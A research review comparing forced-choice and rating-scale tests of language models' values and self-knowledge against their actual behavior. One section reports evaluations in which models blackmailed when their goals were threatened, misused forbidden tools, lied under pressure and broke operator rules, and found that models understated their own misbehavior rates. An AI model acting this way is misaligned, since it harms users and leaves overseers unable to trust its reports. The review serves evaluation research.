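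Ranking the statements prevents a model from calling everything important, but a model could still fill the top column with the eight that sound best. Some models gave nearly the same ranking every time. Zheng and colleagues stress that this stability does not imply agreement with people. They did not also collect ratings of the statements, so their experiment can't show whether ranking changes a model's apparent values.

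Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, did compare ratings with conflicts. Ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, filled in a 40-item Schwartz questionnaire and answered 1,440 questions in which two values clashed. GPT-4o judged how well each answer fitted a value, on the same scale from 1 to 6. The researchers then subtracted each model's average, so the changes show only how values moved relative to each other:

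| Value | Average change from questionnaire to conflicts | Models that moved this way |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition | +0.78 | 10 of 10 |
| Self-direction | +0.65 | 8 of 10 |
| Benevolence (care for people close to you) | +0.64 | 10 of 10 |
| Power | −0.38 | 9 of 10 |
| Universalism | −0.53 | 8 of 10 |
| Conformity | −0.99 | 9 of 10 |

Zhang and colleagues describe this as a move from broad ideals to practical priorities. The results only partly fit another explanation, that models stop giving flattering answers once they have to choose. The fall in universalism fits, since "treat everyone equally" is easy to endorse when it doesn't compete with another value. But power also fell, and it should have risen under this explanation because it is probably the least flattering value in the table. The questionnaire and the conflicts also had different content, so we can't attribute the changes to the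 format.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) describes a cleaner comparison, in which models judged the same pairs of cover letters in both formats. The letters differed in the cultural values they expressed. On three of six cultural dimensions, asking for a preference between two letters gave significantly different results from asking for a separate rating of each. The separate ratings clustered more closely around neutral. The comparison does not show which format is more accurate.

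### Whether forcing a choice creates the preference

Critics object that a forced choice can produce a preference the model would never otherwise express. *Randomness, Not Representation* tests this on the exchange rates between lives. GPT-4o compared 11 countries in pairs on a five-point scale and chose the midpoint, "No preference", for every pair. When the researchers removed that option, the model favored some countries over others. In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), a pilot let models choose between a selfish option, an altruistic one and a balanced one. Every model chose the balanced option every time, so the researchers removed it from the main experiment.

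These results show that the models' forced preferences were not strong enough for them to express when a neutral option was available. But a neutral option can bring back the desirability problem. "No preference" is clearly the most acceptable answer to a question about whose lives matter more, and "balanced" sounds better than selfish or self-sacrificing. A model inclined to give acceptable answers would choose these options regardless of what it chose when forced to decide.

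The most useful evidence comes from *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 24 models to compare Chiu and colleagues' 16 values in the abstract, and allowed the answers "Equal Preference" and "Depends". Depending on the model, between 48.2 and 100 percent of the answers were neutral. The researchers then ranked the values using only the remaining answers, and compared this ranking with the one from forced choices in the dilemmas. The two rankings agreed much better than when the abstract choices were also forced. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7.

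Forcing an answer to an abstract question seems to add noise, since removing the weak preferences improved the agreement. But the same result suggests that forced choices in concrete dilemmas are not entirely arbitrary, because they resemble the preferences that models express when they are allowed to answer neutrally. When the researchers allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas as well, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, many of which had hardly any decisive answers left to rank.

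Evidence from open-ended answers is also mixed. Mazeika and colleagues asked models questions such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, without listing options. The largest models named the painting with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time, so their forced choices carried over to free answers, but the models still had to name a single painting. In the CDEval study, which introduced an earlier cultural benchmark, GPT-4 gave balanced answers to five of six dilemmas when it could answer freely, according to Didenko and colleagues. Ratings may not match free answers any better. In the data of Chetvergov and colleagues, the median correlation between a model's Schwartz ratings and its free-text answers was only 0.04.

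Defenders of forced choice reply that real use also forces trade-offs. In one of Chiu and colleagues' dilemmas, an AI writing teacher instructed to grade only technique notices a hidden cry for help in a student's essay. The AI cannot answer "it depends", because doing nothing in effect puts privacy first. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 chose to alert a human, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not.

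This reply is convincing for situations where the system has to act and no compromise is available. It is weaker when an assistant could ask the user or explain both sides, and weakest for questions like how many Americans are worth one Japanese person, which a chatbot can decline to answer. A tester can find out how much forcing a choice affects the results by repeating the test with a neutral option that describes something the system could really do, such as asking its supervisor.

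## Checking forced-choice answers against what models do

Even a carefully built forced-choice test records only what a model picks from a list. Reducing the skew toward flattering answers doesn't by itself make the answers accurate, since random scores wouldn't have that skew either. For a model without a persona, the external check on accuracy is its behavior.

Evidence that a model's choices are consistent, or that they predict its other choices, is easily mistaken for evidence of how it behaves. Suppose a model chooses honesty over kindness whenever a tester pairs the two, in either order and with different wordings. Its choices are consistent, and they may also predict that it will pick the honest option in a written dilemma about a friend's bad novel. But to find out whether it would tell a real user that their novel is bad, we have to look at what it writes to such users.

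Many of the encouraging results so far are about choices alone. The index of 0.923 that Li and colleagues report for GPT-4o measures how consistent its choices are. Mahajan and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.7 between Llama 3.1 405B's choices between abstract values and its choices in dilemmas. The dilemmas are still questions with two options, although researchers often call the answers "revealed preferences", which makes them sound like behavior. Even this kind of agreement between choices is hard to produce on purpose. When Mahajan and colleagues put a model's own ranking of values into its instructions and repeated the dilemmas, its choices often matched the ranking less well than before.

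### What a behavioral check needs

The tester first needs reliable measurements of behavior. If a model gives in to a user's wrong objection on 6 of 20 questions, the measured rate is 30 percent, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Even a perfect prediction of the true rate would not match such measurements exactly.

The tester also needs answers to questions about the same content in another format, ideally a rating scale. Without them, the tester can't tell from a correlation between forced choices and behavior whether forcing a choice helped.

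The last requirement is a baseline prediction made without using the model's own answers. Suppose nearly all models give in more often on philosophy questions than on mathematics questions. A model's answer that it does the same will be correct, but anyone who had watched a few other models could have predicted that. The answer shows self-knowledge only if it predicts the model's behavior better than a prediction based on other models' behavior.

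### Choosing the situation in which one would misbehave

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar come close to meeting these requirements. They used nine behavioral evaluations:

- Demographic bias in decisions such as loans
- Misuse of forbidden tools under pressure
- Accuracy on knowledge questions
- Giving up a correct answer when a user objects
- Choosing a wrong answer that earns more points
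- Breaking an airline's rules as its customer service agent
- Handing such customers over to a human
- Lying under pressure
- Blackmail and similar acts by an AI agent whose goals are under threat

They tested twelve model entries: six small and mid-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with each of these three tested both with and without reasoning. For each evaluation, they measured how often a model showed the behavior under different conditions, such as different academic subjects. They then asked the model to predict these rates from a description of the situation.

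For the direct question, the researchers asked in how many of 100 such situations "you" would act this way. In a second version, they asked the same about AI agents in general. For the forced choice, they described two situations and asked in which one the model would be more likely to take the action. They swapped the order of the two situations in half of the runs.

In another round, the models saw the exact test items. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and measured behavior:

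| Question | Description only | Exact test items |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question about "you" | +0.04 | +0.24 |
| The same question about AI agents in general | +0.16 | +0.28 |
| Forced choice between two situations | +0.22 | +0.22 |

With only a description, the forced choice did best, but its correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in behavior. Averaging the measured behavior of the other models gave a correlation of 0.53 without asking the models any questions.

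The forced choice has no result for demographic bias, the evaluation on which the direct question did worst. Leaving that evaluation out of the direct question's average raises it only to about +0.05, so the comparison hardly changes.

Some of the gain comes from how the researchers scored the answers. When asked directly about misusing tools, the models said they wouldn't do it in any of the situations. Identical answers can't rank the situations, so the researchers counted them as a correlation of zero. In a forced choice, the model has to name one situation, which raised the correlation to +0.21. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that forced choice helps when models asked directly deny the behavior in every situation, but that it has no general advantage.

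However, the correlation rose just as much for knowledge questions, from +0.06 to +0.29, even though models have no misbehavior to deny there. Models may be better at saying which of two subjects is harder than at estimating a percentage for each, an explanation Blandfort and Pawar also consider possible.

The researchers also tried a survey technique that lets respondents hide an embarrassing answer. The model saw a list of behaviors and reported how many it would engage in, but not which ones. The researchers compared its answers for lists with and without the sensitive behavior to estimate how often the model would engage in that behavior. On four evaluations with the six smaller models, these estimates had an average correlation of zero with actual behavior, so removing the need to confess was not enough to make the answers informative.

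Direct answers were also too favorable. On average, the models predicted rates of misbehavior for themselves that were 19 percentage points below the measured rates, and the gap was 42 points for misuse of tools. When the models saw the exact items, the average gap fell to 9 points. A forced choice can't show whether a model understates its misbehavior, because it ranks the situations without giving a rate for any of them.

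### Self-knowledge or knowledge of AI assistants

Blandfort and Pawar think the useful part of the answers reflects general knowledge of how AI assistants behave. Asking about "you" worked no better than asking about AI agents in general. When the models saw the exact items, their answers about themselves correlated at 0.27 with their own behavior and at 0.25 with other models' behavior.

Models also showed no special insight into themselves when given a record of their own behavior. They saw their measured behavior in some conditions and predicted it in the rest, with a correlation of +0.19. Claude Sonnet 4 reached +0.28 when it predicted another model's behavior from the same record.

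This explanation is less certain for the forced choice. The published results don't include a version in which models compared the two situations for AI agents in general, so we don't know whether the +0.22 would have stayed the same. Blandfort and Pawar infer from the results of the direct questions that the +0.22 reflects general knowledge.

The airline evaluation is a better test of self-knowledge, because the models broke different rules and the average of the other models did not predict a given model's behavior (correlation −0.09). The correlation with behavior was +0.13 for the forced choice and +0.01 for the direct question. This is at most weak evidence of self-knowledge, since each correlation is based on only seven conditions.

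The averages also hide a large difference between models with and without reasoning:

| Model | Forced choice without reasoning | Forced choice with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.26 | +0.42 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.12 | +0.39 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +0.01 | +0.45 |

The direct question stayed between −0.11 and +0.12 for all six entries. The two columns cover slightly different evaluations, because some models never misbehaved in some of them, so there was nothing to predict. Even so, forced choices by strong models that reason first may be considerably more informative than the overall +0.22 suggests. But these choices may also just reflect better reasoning about AI assistants in general. When the models saw the exact items, reasoning improved the predictions of GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but also their answers about a generic agent.

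The experiment did not test desirability matching. Each pair contained the same action in two different situations, and nobody rated how bad the action would look in each. Asking whether a model would give in more easily on law or on chemistry is also different from asking whether it is more agreeable than diligent. The experiment shows that comparisons can contain some information about behavior that direct answers lack, but it does not show that this is true of a matched personality or values test.

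### Whether preferred outcomes improve a model's work

Values inferred from pairwise choices raise the same problem. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models work harder for outcomes they appear to prefer. They fitted utilities to seven models' choices between outcomes in four areas, such as saving people from different countries or adopting different policies. In all 28 combinations of model and area, the utilities predicted more than the required 85 percent of held-out choices.

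They then told each model that it was entering a competition and that, if its work won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving 1,000 people of a certain religion. The models wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese texts. For each comparison, the researchers gave a model the same task twice, once with an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once with one from the bottom third. Three other models judged which result was better, without seeing the promised outcomes.

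To make sure that the judges could detect a difference in quality, the researchers also varied the prompt in other ways. The percentages leave out ties:

| First version | Second version | Comparisons won by the first |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility outcome | Low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to make an effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
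| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

Promising the models a high-utility outcome did not reliably improve their work. The margin of error runs from 48.7 to 53.6 percent, so a small effect is possible, but it would be tiny compared with the effect of asking for more effort. That request clearly improved quality in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so the models evidently had room to do better. Promising a high-utility outcome did not clearly improve quality in any of them. The work got worse when winning would have funded something harmful, so the promised outcomes did have some effect.

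Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these preferences are not desires that motivate the models. The experiment supports this for effort on writing tasks, but a preference could influence behavior in other ways. A model might recommend its preferred policy more often without writing better essays to get it funded. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and which requests they refused, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

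*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) also found a link between answers and behavior. Models rated their motivation for tasks, and in separate sessions they chose one of two tasks and carried it out. When a model chose the same task both times it saw a pair, it had rated that task an average of 12 points higher than the other. When it switched, the ratings did not differ significantly. This test is closer to behavior than a dilemma is, because the model did the task it chose. But the ratings predicted which task the model chose, which is still a choice between two options.

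Strategic games test behavior that is less similar to the question. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the preferences that models show in one-off decisions with those that best explain how they play games. Models appeared to care more about their partner's payoff and the environment in the one-off decisions than in the games. Every model showed high concern for the environment in the one-off decisions and much less in the games. The models therefore looked better in the one-off decisions, even though they weren't rating themselves.

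These results suggest that choices predict behavior best when the behavior closely resembles the question. A model's preferences between options can give a tester some idea of what the model will recommend, but they may not predict how hard it works or how it plays a game.

### What rating-scale answers miss

Comparisons with behavior are more common for rating scales. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, gave eight open models a long and a short questionnaire on Schwartz's ten values, and a long and a short one on the Big Five. They compared the results with how likely each model was to produce each of five possible responses to 104 real questions from ordinary users. Earlier research with 681 people had established which values and traits the responses express.

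The researchers ranked the values and traits for each model by both methods. These are the average correlations between the rankings:

| Comparison | Values | Big Five |
|---|---|---|
| Long questionnaire with short questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Response probabilities with long questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Response probabilities with short questionnaire | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The questionnaires agreed well with each other but poorly with the models' likely responses. Power, one of the less flattering values, ranked higher in the response probabilities than in the long questionnaire for all eight models. People's questionnaire profiles helped predict which of the responses they identified with, so unsuitable responses alone do not explain the low correlations. The probabilities only partly measure behavior, because the models did not write the responses themselves.

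Song and colleagues think that models recognize what a questionnaire measures. Given a definition of a trait, the models could usually tell which questionnaire statements belonged to it, but they could hardly do so for the responses to users. The researchers then made the statements less obvious, for example by replacing "is talkative" with a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others run out of things to say. In the Big Five questionnaire, the trait a statement measured then explained 24 percent of the variation in answers, down from 49 percent. The answers also agreed better with the response probabilities, for both the values and the Big Five.

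*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) also found a gap between how models rate themselves and how they respond to described situations. The relationship was inconsistent, and for several traits, higher self-ratings generally went with less of the corresponding behavior.

Assigning a model a persona doesn't make its questionnaire answers match its behavior either. Song and colleagues told models to answer as members of particular groups, such as young people or conservatives. The questionnaire scores mostly shifted as they would for real members of those groups, but the response probabilities did not. *The Personality Illusion* similarly found that assigning a persona changed a model's self-report as intended but had little or inconsistent effect on its behavior. So when Okada and colleagues recover a persona's traits from a forced-choice test, their result shows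 that the model can answer the test in character, but not that it would behave in character elsewhere.

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, object that self-reports are bound to do badly in such comparisons, because broad traits like the Big Five predict specific behaviors only weakly even in people. They propose asking about the intention to do one specific thing. Their criticism is fair when a study compares Agreeableness with a single task, but Blandfort and Pawar did ask about specific behaviors, and the direct answers still gave them almost no information about what the models would do.

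No one seems to have run an equivalent of Song and colleagues' experiment with desirability-matched pairs yet. It would be fairly easy to add because their experiment used rankings, and a forced-choice test also ranks traits. A researcher could give the models the same statements as ratings and as matched pairs, then check which ranking better predicts how the models respond to users.

Matching statements on desirability might not help much on its own. It hides which answer is more flattering, but "Respect others" is as easy to recognize as a statement about Agreeableness in a pair as it is on a rating scale. Less obvious statements improved the agreement for ratings, so the researcher should also try them in the pairs, after collecting desirability ratings for the new wording.
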